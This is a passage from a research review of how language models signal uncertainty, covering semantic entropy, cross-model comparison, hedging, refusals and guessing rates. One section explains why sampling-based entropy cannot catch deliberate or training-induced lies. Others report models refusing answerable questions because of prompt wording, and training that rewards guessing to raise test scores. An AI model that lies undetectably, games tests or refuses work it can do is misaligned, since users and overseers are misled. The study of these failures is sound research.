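Certainty is an imperfect guide to correctness, so some wrong answers will look certain by chance. If chance alone explained these errors, the child's text and the text about Bob should produce unrelated sets of them. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in either. For comparison, they drew 10,000 random subsets of the same size from all the wrong answers.

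For the base Llama model on trivia, using semantic entropy to measure certainty, the overlap was 17%, compared with 3% by chance. Two lists of 100 errors with that overlap would share about 29, compared with 5 by chance. The overlap exceeded chance for every model, question set and measure of certainty, but sometimes only slightly. For the same Llama model on Google searches, it was 7%, compared with 3% by chance.

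Chance therefore can't explain all the high-certainty errors, and some questions are more likely than others to produce them. But most of these errors appeared with only one of the two prompts, so they also depend heavily on how the user asks.

### Artificial and ordinary prompts

The text about Bob is weak evidence about ordinary use because it describes him as the less able of two students and says that guessing is better than leaving a question blank. A model continuing this text may give the answer Bob would plausibly give, even if it could recall the right one. Nothing in the child's text suggests that a wrong answer is expected, but few users write a paragraph about their school project before asking a trivia question.

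*HACK*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, used 56 prompts that were more natural, including requests for help and instructions to answer factually without speculating. Annotators rated these prompts as neutral. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were high-certainty errors, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. With semantic entropy as the measure, the share was 15% to 31% for the three instruction-tuned models. High-certainty errors again overlapped between prompts more than chance would predict.

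Even a request for accuracy could produce an error. Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision". The wording may not be the only cause of such changes, because the researchers included three worked examples when they tested a model's knowledge but only one when they tried to induce errors.

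How often these confident errors occur also depends on the overall error rate. With natural prompts, the base Mistral model gave wrong answers to about 5% of the trivia questions it knew, and semantic entropy rated about 11% of those errors as certain, which is roughly 0.6% of the known questions. For Google searches, the figures are 9% and 20%, or about 1.8% of the known questions. These are rough estimates because the two percentages in each pair come from slightly different sets of prompts. They also leave out confident errors on questions the model doesn't know, which both studies exclude by design.

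Rewording the question should expose some of these errors, since a change of prompt caused them. In *HACK*, of all the errors one model made with either of two kinds of prompt, 29% to 47% occurred with both. If both kinds cause equally many errors, about 45% to 64% of the errors made with one will recur with the other. A system that asked in both ways would get conflicting answers for the remaining 36% to 55%. Neither study tested rewording as a way to detect errors, so these figures only indicate what it could achieve. Rewording can't help if a model gives the same false answer however the question is worded.

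### How often unanimous answers are wrong

The finding in *Semantic Energy* that nearly half of unanimous answers can be wrong comes from one model on one set of questions, Qwen3-8B on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. The paper's results imply these error rates among questions on which all of a model's samples had the same meaning:

| Model | Chinese SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
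|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 23% | 14% |

The error rate for unanimous answers therefore varies about threefold across only two models and two question sets. A developer can't assume that one model's rate applies to another, and even the lowest rate, 14%, would be too high for medical advice.

Semantic entropy is zero for all these answers, so it can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. *Semantic Energy* tries to do so with the raw scores, or logits, that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the raw scores for C and D are 12 and 8 for one question, and 5 and 1 for another. The probabilities are the same in both cases because only the difference between the scores matters. The paper hypothesizes that higher raw scores indicate more training on the subject. It averages the raw scores of the tokens in each answer, then combines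 the results for answers with the same meaning.

Among unanimous answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy necessarily has 0.5. The practical gain is small. For Qwen3-8B on Chinese SimpleQA, a cut-off that keeps 95% of the right answers also keeps 80% of the wrong ones, so the error rate among the unanimous answers that the system gives would fall only from 44% to 40%.

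The method also lacks a firm theoretical basis. Adding 10 to every raw score leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't make the scores' overall level meaningful. *Semantic Energy* acknowledges that the loss doesn't fix the scores' scale, and attributes their usefulness to side effects of how developers initialise and regularise a network.

Raw scores may help less on ambiguous questions. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained small networks to predict Qwen3-14B's errors from different uncertainty scores. On a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 is a perfect ranking, the raw-score method reached 0.75 on trivia and semantic entropy reached 0.64. On AmbigQA, a set with many ambiguous questions, the raw-score method reached 0.39 and semantic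 entropy 0.42.

### Comparing different models

When a model repeats an error, its sampled answers agree, but other models may answer differently. *HACK* gives some reason to expect this. On questions that two models could both answer correctly, the errors that prompts induced in them overlapped by only 9% to 16%.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, it calculates how similar the model's answers are to one another and subtracts their similarity to the other models' answers. Suppose a model always says, incorrectly, that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, and only a quarter of the other models' answers match. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the difference is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75,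 even though the model's own answers all agree.

The researchers then add this gap to the model's own disagreement:

(1 − self-similarity) + (self-similarity − cross-similarity) = 1 − cross-similarity

Self-similarity cancels out, so the final score is simply the average difference between the model's answers and those of the comparison models.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with ten from five models, two from each. On average, using several models raised the AUROC by 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts, 0.14 on questions within a conversation and 0.13 on translation from German. Among the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did. This suggests that comparing answers across models detects some confident errors.

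The method also helped with two larger commercial models, both now old. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still close to guessing.

A better ranking did not always make a system much more accurate. When the smaller models answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty, the comparison raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2% on questions that combine several facts, and from 69.0% to 70.2% on trivia. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%.

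Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing several models' answers works best when the models have the same knowledge, because their correct answers then agree and their wrong answers tend to differ. If the models have different knowledge, the others' mistakes can make a correct answer look doubtful. The number of samples also understates the cost of using several models, because a developer has to run or pay for all of them.

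### Shared misconceptions and deliberate falsehoods

Comparing models can't expose an error they all share, such as a misconception common in their training text. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their method brought little improvement in AUROC on TruthfulQA. They attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, which makes right answers look different from one another. Shared misconceptions would also limit the improvement, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

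A model may also repeat a falsehood because someone instructed it to or because training rewarded doing so. Farquhar and colleagues exclude lies told for a reward from what semantic entropy can detect. If a developer instructs a model to say, falsely, that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, sampling measures how reliably the model follows the instruction, and perfect compliance gives an entropy of 0. If the instruction is to give any wrong answer, the model might choose G12D, G12V or G13D, so its entropy could be high even if it answers correctly without the instruction.

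Training that rewards one particular false claim should make that claim more frequent and reduce the entropy of the sampled answers, while training that rewards any flattering answer could leave the model giving several different ones. Neither Simhi and colleagues nor *HACK* asked models to lie or measured the entropy of deliberate falsehoods, so their figures of 10% to 40% and 9% to 43% don't show how often sampling would miss a lie.

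An instructed lie may be easier to expose by changing the conditions than by drawing more samples. For the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues asked models the same question with and without pressure to lie. But removing the instruction won't help if training produced the lie. A model trained differently might give another answer, but the disagreement would not show which model was right.

### Questions with several right answers

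Disagreement can also wrongly suggest ignorance when a model knows the answer. To test this, Tomov and colleagues started with questions that have several right answers, drawn from two existing sets, MAQA and AmbigQA. To estimate how often each answer should appear, they searched English Wikipedia for passages that contained both the question's keywords and one of its answers, then used a program to check that each passage stated the relevant fact.

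Tomov and colleagues counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna as the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, which gives shares of 67% and 33%. The finished sets contain 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They treat the distance between a model's distribution of answers and these shares as the model's epistemic uncertainty. They calculate how often a score ranks the one with the greater distance, of two questions, as more uncertain, and the result is on the same scale as AUROC.

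| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The semantic entropy ranges cover six models, and the disagreement ranges cover a group of base models and a group of instruction-tuned models. On MAQA, comparing models was no better than guessing, although it had helped with confident errors. This matches Tomov and colleagues' proof that neither kind of score can distinguish ignorance from a choice among several right answers.

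On the most ambiguous questions, some scores ranked questions in the wrong order. A model that knows all the right answers may spread its samples among them, which gives it higher entropy than a model that knows only one answer and repeats it.

The results for different sizes of Gemma 3 support this explanation. As the model grew from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, semantic entropy's ranking score rose from 0.78 to 0.91 on trivia but fell from 0.69 to 0.55 on MAQA. The smallest model often couldn't give any of the right answers and its guesses varied widely, so high entropy was still a sign of ignorance. The larger model could give more right answers, and more of its variation was between right answers.

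### Is Wikipedia's frequency the right standard?

A model can have high epistemic uncertainty by Tomov and colleagues' standard even if it is never wrong, as the fire triangle question showed. A score of 0.52 on MAQA means that semantic entropy hardly predicts how far a model's answers depart from Wikipedia's frequencies, so entropy may still be useful for detecting wrong answers to such questions.

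Tomov and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that a model with unlimited training data would reproduce the frequencies in that data, though they acknowledge that nobody has shown this for language models. They also note that models do better on facts that appear more often. Counting facts in two other collections of text gave similar results, which supports the accuracy of the counts but doesn't show that a good answerer should match them.

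Disagreement looks more useful as a signal to abstain in studies that accept any right answer. In the experiment by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, semantic entropy scored 0.42 on AmbigQA, well above the 0 for random rejection but below its 0.64 on trivia. Difficulty may explain some of that gap, since Qwen3-14B got many more of the AmbigQA questions wrong.

*Why Don't You Know?* controls for such differences by using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks information needed to answer it. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers. A version with one answer might ask which faction supported the king, and an incomplete version might not specify the war.

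The three models tested were right on 65–69% of the questions with one correct answer and 71–77% of those with several correct answers, so the questions with several answers were not harder. Yet uncertainty scores correlated most strongly with correctness on the single-answer questions. When several answers were correct, scores based on token probabilities sometimes predicted errors better than disagreement among sampled answers did.

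Tomov and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models kept choosing the same answer on most questions in their two ambiguous sets, so entropy was zero. This avoids false alarms when that answer is right, but it also removes information that could help on other questions. On trivia, the ranking score of semantic entropy fell after instruction tuning from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen, although it rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama.

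### Detecting ambiguity

A system that could detect ambiguous questions could give less weight to disagreement among its answers to them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a detector to estimate the probability that a question is ambiguous, then built two systems that use this estimate. The first combines an error predictor for ambiguous questions with another for the rest. The second adjusts a single predictor's output according to the estimated ambiguity.

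For Qwen3-14B, the better of the two systems raised semantic entropy's result from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on trivia. These gains are large given that the ambiguity detector was weak, with an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on trivia.

Recognising ambiguity probably does not explain all of the improvement. Replacing the detector's estimates with the actual ambiguity labels gave smaller gains, to 0.47 and 0.67. For another uncertainty score, the detector raised the result on trivia from 0.20 to 0.57, while the labels left it at 0.20. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The detector may also have learned to recognise difficult questions. It helped much less when the predictor already had all six uncertainty scores, raising the result only from 0.56 to 0.57 on AmbigQA and from 0.79 to 0.81 on trivia.

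Knowing that a question is ambiguous also doesn't reveal what the user meant. This matters most for incomplete questions, where the best response is often to ask for the missing information. The models in *Why Don't You Know?* usually assumed one reading instead, but their stated confidence was among the better signals that information was missing, especially in the larger models. Asking a model how sure it is may therefore show that a question is incomplete even when the model's sampled answers agree.

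### Asking for clarification

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding when to ask for clarification. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films. The method first prompts the model several times to list all plausible answers, such as Sterling Holloway and Scarlett Johansson. For each name, the model writes a more specific question whose answer would be that name, for example by adding the film's year, and then answers that question several times. The method keeps the name only if it is the most common answer to the new question and appears often enough.

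The system abstains if no names are left, answers if one is left, and asks the user for clarification if there are two or more. So it asks for clarification when samples disagree but the model has a stable answer for each interpretation. If the model can't reproduce its answers, the disagreement looks more like guessing.

Tang and colleagues tested how well their method finds the right answers a model can give, using a curated set of 100 ambiguous questions. They measured this with F1, which is high only if the method's list of answers contains most of the right ones and few wrong ones. With GPT-5.4-mini, the method scored 74 out of 100, compared with 56 for collecting the answers from 50 ordinary samples. With GPT-5.5, it scored about 69, while an older method based on clarifications scored 78, though the researchers had adjusted the older method's threshold for each model and question set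 to maximise F1. In most tests, their method also chose correctly between answering, clarifying and abstaining more often than the model did when asked directly.

The right action in this test depends on what the model knows. If a model knows only the cast of the 2016 film, the method should find one name, and the test counts answering as correct. A user who meant the 1967 film would still get the wrong name and no warning that the question was ambiguous.

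The process also misses confident errors. A model that has learned the wrong name for the actor who voiced the snake in the 1967 film can still write a clear question about the film and give that name every time. The program would then keep the name as part of the model's knowledge. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such an error is hard to distinguish from knowledge when a system has access only to the model's answers.

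## Whether models say "I don't know" when their answers vary

Most users see a single answer, so they can't tell how much a model's answers would vary if they asked again. They depend on the model to decline to answer, or to hedge with words such as "I think" or "possibly". In most studies, models hedge only slightly more when their sampled answers disagree. Whether a model declines also depends on the prompt and on how its developer trained it.

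### Counting refusals among the samples

Refusals complicate measures of disagreement such as entropy. If a model is asked ten times which mutation sotorasib targets and every answer is "I don't know", the answers form one group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten were KRAS G12C. Five refusals and five answers of G12C give 0.69 nats, the same as an even split between G12C and G12D, although only the second split contains conflicting answers.

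If all refusals form one group and make up a share r of the samples, the entropy is

H = h(r) + (1 − r) × (entropy of the remaining answers)

where h(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r). The term h(r) measures how evenly the samples split between declining and answering, which has nothing to do with whether the answers conflict. Reporting the refusal share and the entropy of the remaining answers separately avoids the confusion.

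| Ten samples | Entropy, refusals as a group | Refusal share | Entropy of the answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 G12C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 refusals | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| 5 refusals, 5 G12C | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 G12C, 5 G12D | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 refusals, 5 different answers | 1.50 | 0.5 | 1.61 |

Studies handle refusals differently. When a model consistently refuses a question, its responses have low entropy, which Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) call an artefact of the measure in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They separate questions that a model always declines from those that it answers in at least one sample. In their biography test, Farquhar and colleagues instead set the entropy to its maximum when most responses contained a refusal phrase. This suits a system for flagging doubtful claims, but it can't show whether disagreement coincides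 with admitting ignorance, because it counts the admission as disagreement.

Another approach is to forbid refusals. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, told a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that if it was unsure, it should give its best guess "without indicating uncertainty". The samples contain only answers, so their spread measures disagreement about the answer. But they can't show whether the model would have admitted ignorance if allowed to. A model that would normally decline a question every time may produce ten different guesses under this instruction. Its refusals match its disagreement perfectly, but a researcher would have to use both prompts to find out.

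In a separate step, Jenane and colleagues showed the model the question and its answer and asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. Before any further training, this stated probability had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with their sampling-based score, or 0.17 if the model reasoned first. The score measured disagreement under one instruction and the model assessed itself under another, so some of the mismatch may come from the change of instruction. The model also gave the probability because the researchers asked for it, which is different from volunteering that it doesn't know.

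Many studies of hedging drop the questions that a model declines to answer. This removes the model's clearest admissions of ignorance, so the results describe only how models word the answers they give. The share of dropped questions is usually small, but it grows when the prompt encourages caution. In one of the studies below, the share rose from 1% with a plain prompt to 10% with a prompt that asked for hedges.

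Measured refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. *MARO* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, compares automatic and human verdicts on whether 80 responses to unanswerable questions were refusals. A language model used as a judge agreed with the human verdict in only 45 cases, while simple rules agreed in 67. One system cleanly refused all ten unanswerable questions in a run, but also refused 18 of the 90 answerable ones. Another refused none of the ten cleanly but hedged on most of them, so it would appear never to admit a problem if only clean refusals were counted.

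### Scoring a model's wording against its samples

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the score that most later studies use. For a short answer it is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the answer being true, judging only by its wording. A language model estimates this, and its estimates agreed well with a survey of how people interpret expressions of uncertainty. Confidence is the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict the answer.

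Suppose a model writes "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" without hedging, so the answer's decisiveness is 1, but 12 of 20 further samples contradict it. The answer's confidence is then 0.4, and so is its faithfulness. If the model had written "I think it may be KRAS G12D" and this wording had a decisiveness of 0.5, faithfulness would have been 0.9. The same hedge would score only 0.5 if every sample supported the answer, because the score also penalises unnecessary hedging. Faithfulness does not depend on whether G12D is correct.

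Yona and colleagues tested Gemini and GPT models that are now obsolete. With an ordinary prompt, none of them hedged, even when their samples often contradicted the answer. When asked to hedge if uncertain, they sometimes did, but their hedging correlated only weakly with disagreement among their samples. They hedged on some answers that their samples supported and stated others without hedging even though their samples disagreed.

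To compare models, Yona and colleagues average the score over all levels of confidence from 0 to 1, giving each level equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With the ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When they were asked to hedge, the best score was 0.70.

But an average above 0.5 doesn't prove that a model hedges more when its answers disagree. A model that gave every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because confidence levels between 0 and 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. That is higher than any model scored in the 2024 study, yet users couldn't tell from its hedges which answers to doubt. A correlation between wording and disagreement is therefore more informative than the average score.

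### How strongly hedging follows disagreement

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar score to 16 models on ten question sets. Models that weren't asked to express uncertainty often sounded almost fully certain even when their sampled answers varied widely. With the best of five simple prompts for each question set, the models' average faithfulness ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their own confidence raised faithfulness by up to 61%, though some of that gain could come from hedging more often rather than from hedging on the right questions.

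Liu and colleagues also compared each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across question sets. The rank correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.65, and for 14 of the 16 models they were too weak to distinguish from zero. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, had the highest correlation. Because these correlations compare averages, they show only that models don't hedge more on question sets where their answers vary more. Within each set, a model could still hedge more on the questions where its answers vary more.

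Ji and colleagues correlated each question's semantic entropy with the average amount of hedging in a model's sampled answers. They found a moderate correlation on trivia but almost none on some harder questions. PopQA, the hardest of the three sets for these two models, asks about many obscure people and things.

| Model | Question set | Correlation | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia | 0.59 | 5.4% |
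| Llama 3.1 8B | Google searches | 0.38 | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 0.05 | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Trivia | 0.46 | 1.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Google searches | 0.24 | 6.1% |
| Mistral 7B | PopQA | 0.15 | 15.4% |

For both models, the correlation falls as refusals become more common. When a model always declines a question, its wording is as cautious as possible but its entropy is near 0, which could explain much of the fall. The Llama model may therefore express its ignorance on PopQA better than its correlation of 0.05 suggests. But the questions also get harder from one set to the next, so the figures can't separate the effect of refusals from the effect of difficulty.

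Hedging and entropy carry partly different information. In eight of nine tests by Ji and colleagues, combining the two predicted wrong answers with a higher AUROC than using either alone. On PopQA, the Llama model's AUROC rose from 0.71 with entropy alone to 0.76 with both. Ji and colleagues also traced hedging to a single direction in the models' internal activity, and *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) supports this finding. A model's wording may therefore change without any change in its knowledge.

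### What a model means by "perhaps"

A model might use hedges consistently but give them unusual meanings. If it wrote "perhaps" only when nearly all its samples agreed, human readers would misunderstand it, but a developer could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 question sets. For each hedging phrase, they calculated how well the model's other samples supported the sentences containing it.

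Different phrases meant nearly the same thing. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of the phrases' average support by its mean and got values from 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.29 for a small Llama model. GPT-5's value was 0.16, so if the average support for its phrases were 0.80, a typical phrase would differ from that by only about 0.13. The underlying support ranged from nearly 0 to 1 within most question sets, so the models had plenty of variation to express.

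The models distinguished sentences with a hedge from sentences without one. Most of them ranked the phrases in a similar order across question sets when "no hedge" counted as a phrase. When Liu and Cohan excluded it, the average rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A hedge from these models is therefore a rough warning, and the choice between "probably" and "possibly" means little.

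### Reasoning models that sound hesitant

Reasoning models write long passages full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which might look like honest signs of doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording tracks disagreement among a model's samples in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. Two passages can take different routes to the same answer, so the researchers kept the reasoning up to a given step, drew ten new continuations from there, and counted how many were consistent with the original step. They did this for up to 20 steps per passage.

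The rank correlation between how decisive the text sounded and how often the continuations agreed with it was 0.16 for steps and 0.10 for whole passages. For whole passages, decisiveness correlated much more strongly, at 0.63, with a score based on token probabilities. Gani and colleagues suggest this is because token probabilities follow surface wording. A study that used only token probabilities would therefore give a much more favourable picture of the same reasoning.

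Training a model to reason can also make its wording more hesitant without lowering its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on examples of long reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the wording fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while a confidence score computed from the model's internal states and token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93. A similar comparison with a Llama model gave the same pattern. The comparisons didn't measure disagreement among sampled answers, so they don't show whether the trained models' answers also became more varied.

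### Whether hedges and refusals warn of errors

Users care more about whether an answer is wrong than about whether a hedge matches the model's samples. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports unprompted hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The error rate was 64.0% for answers with a hedge and 40.2% for the rest, so a hedge is a reason for caution, but answers without one are still often wrong. Ranking answers by risk of error from their wording gave an AUROC of only 0.56.

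Models were no better at disclosing when they had guessed what the user meant. When a question left out whom or what it was about, models either asked for clarification or chose an interpretation and answered. Those answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, but models first stated their assumption or mentioned the missing information in only 27 of 471.

Refusals are harder to evaluate because we can't see what the model would have answered. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, solve this by letting a model decline questions, then asking those questions again with an instruction to answer. Suppose a model declines 30 of 100 questions and gets 24 of those wrong when it has to answer, while it gets 21 of the other 70 wrong. Its error rate is 80% on the questions it declined and 30% on the rest, so its refusals help identify the questions it would get wrong.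 If it had declined at random, both rates would be about 45%.

From these counts, Pan and colleagues estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means no relationship. The estimate assumes a particular statistical relationship between the two probabilities. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five open models scored between 0.36 and 0.54, so they mostly declined questions they would have got wrong, but far from reliably. When the prompt included a document that didn't contain the answer, the average index fell from 0.48 to 0.32.

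Refusals in the sample can also help measure uncertainty. To check their Refusal Index, Pan and colleagues sampled 100 responses per question without forcing an answer, and used the share of refusals as the uncertainty score. A model's index closely matched how well this score separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong. Calculating entropy with refusals counted as just another answer therefore discards information contained in the share of refusals.

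However, the index links refusals to errors, not to disagreement. A model may decline questions that it would get wrong in the same way every time if forced to answer, and these refusals would raise the index even though its samples agree. Such cases are plausible because *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and later studies suggest that models have information about their own accuracy beyond whether their samples agree. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models abstention as depending on both the confidence measured in an earlier forced answer and the difficulty of the question.

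### Hedge or decline?

Models are imperfect at choosing which questions to refuse, so a cautious model withholds right answers as well as wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) therefore argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models should usually give an uncertain answer and hedge it, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again.

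Hedging when sampled answers disagree would show users the disagreement without any repeated sampling. Matching hedges to disagreement is also easier than matching them to the truth, because it depends only on the model's own behaviour. But a perfectly faithful model would still state an error flatly if it repeated that error in every sample. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such errors honest mistakes that only more knowledge can correct. If models hedged every answer to be safe, users would again be unable to tell which ones to check.

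### Refusals that the prompt causes

A prompt can lead a model to decline questions it can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When the prompt added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Without that option, they correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had marked "Unknown", which is better than guessing.

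In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, changing the label of the abstention option from "Unknown" to an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had little effect, shifting the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. One response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. In 40.6% of the cases where models abstained, their written reasoning had already reached the correct answer, according to a separate program.

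The paper concludes that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention, but the logic problems allow another reading. In such problems, a third option beside "true" and "false" conventionally means that the premises don't settle the question, so a model that chooses it may be making a mistaken claim about the problem rather than admitting ignorance. This would explain why the models nearly always attributed these refusals to the question. Removing the option also reveals that the premises do settle the question, which could account for some of the 66%.

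On either reading, a refusal isn't a reliable sign that a model's answers would vary. The refusals persisted when the researchers drew new responses, and changed little with temperature. Repeated sampling with "Unknown" as an option would therefore often produce agreement on "Unknown". Finding out whether the model had a stable answer would require a second prompt without that option.

The effect nearly disappeared on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the three models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, asking each multiple-choice question once with four answers and once with "I don't know" added at a random position. These models also rarely chose "I don't know", and in several tests they never did. They often switched to a different answer instead. On one question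 set, a Qwen model changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another answer.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal use this instability to decide when to abstain, withholding both answers if they differ. On average, this cut the share of questions answered wrongly from 40% to 20%, but it also withheld right answers to about another 9% of questions. Just offering "I don't know" as an option reduced wrong answers only to 38%. For these small models, a change of answer was a much better sign of ignorance than choosing "I don't know". The words "I don't know" may not have caused the changes, because inserting any fifth option can move some of the others down the list, and an answer's position may affect a model's choice.

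### Blaming the question

"I don't know" can mean that the question has no definite answer or that the model can't find it. A user should rephrase the question in the first case and consult another source in the second. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models could tell the two apart on more than 3,500 questions. Some questions were difficult but answerable, and others were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. For each question, a model could answer, report that the question was defective, or report that it was beyond its ability.

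Ren and colleagues gave each model two F1 scores out of 100, one for recognising defective questions and one for recognising its own failures on answerable questions. On questions that required knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for defective questions but 29.0 for its own failures. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 78.2 and 66.6, although it answered far fewer of the questions correctly. A model that answers more questions correctly is therefore not necessarily better at admitting when it doesn't know.

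The largest change appeared between two versions of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. On mathematics, the ordinary version scored 84.8 for recognising its own failures and the reasoning version scored 0.0. The two versions were about equally good at recognising defective questions and had almost the same accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason teaches it to expect a solution, so when it finds none it labels the question defective. GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, scored 89.5 on the same test, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect. The two Qwen versions also had different post-training, which may explain the drop instead.

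These results help explain why disagreement among a model's sampled answers doesn't always match whether it admits ignorance. Two models might give equally varied answers to a difficult problem and both abstain, but one might output that the problem is too hard, which admits ignorance, and the other that the problem lacks information, which does not.

### How often released models guess

Released models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, published comparable hallucination rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The firm defines this rate as the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

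| Model | Share of guesses |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% and declined the rest, while Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4%. The gap probably arises because developers train models to follow different policies on when to answer. As Kalai and colleagues argue, a developer who wants high scores on tests that don't penalise wrong answers has reason to train a model to guess. General ability doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both ranked near the top of the firm's overall index.

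Pan and colleagues' experiments support the idea that how often a model refuses is a policy, separate from its ability to tell which questions it will get wrong. They tested four prompts that encouraged different degrees of caution. Relative to their averages, the refusal rate varied about four times as much between prompts as the Refusal Index, which measures that ability. A prompt could easily make a model decline more often, but it hardly improved the model's choice of which questions to decline. Training could also change the rate, though it could improve the choice as well.

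A low rate of guessing doesn't prove that a model knows its limits. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Declining a question that the model would have answered correctly also lowers the rate, because the question then counts among those it didn't answer correctly. In results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, Yona, Geva and Matias found that most leading models seldom declined and made many errors, while those that often declined also missed questions they would have answered correctly.

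The guessing rate also can't show whether a model admits ignorance when its sampled answers disagree. Suppose two models each fail to answer 400 questions correctly, and each would give varying answers to 200 of them if it had to guess. One model declines those 200 and answers the others wrongly. The other declines the 200 on which its guesses would all agree and answers the rest wrongly. Both have a guessing rate of 50%, even though only the first declines when its answers would vary. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask the same questions again, require an answer, and compare several samples.

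## Experiments on what happens inside the model

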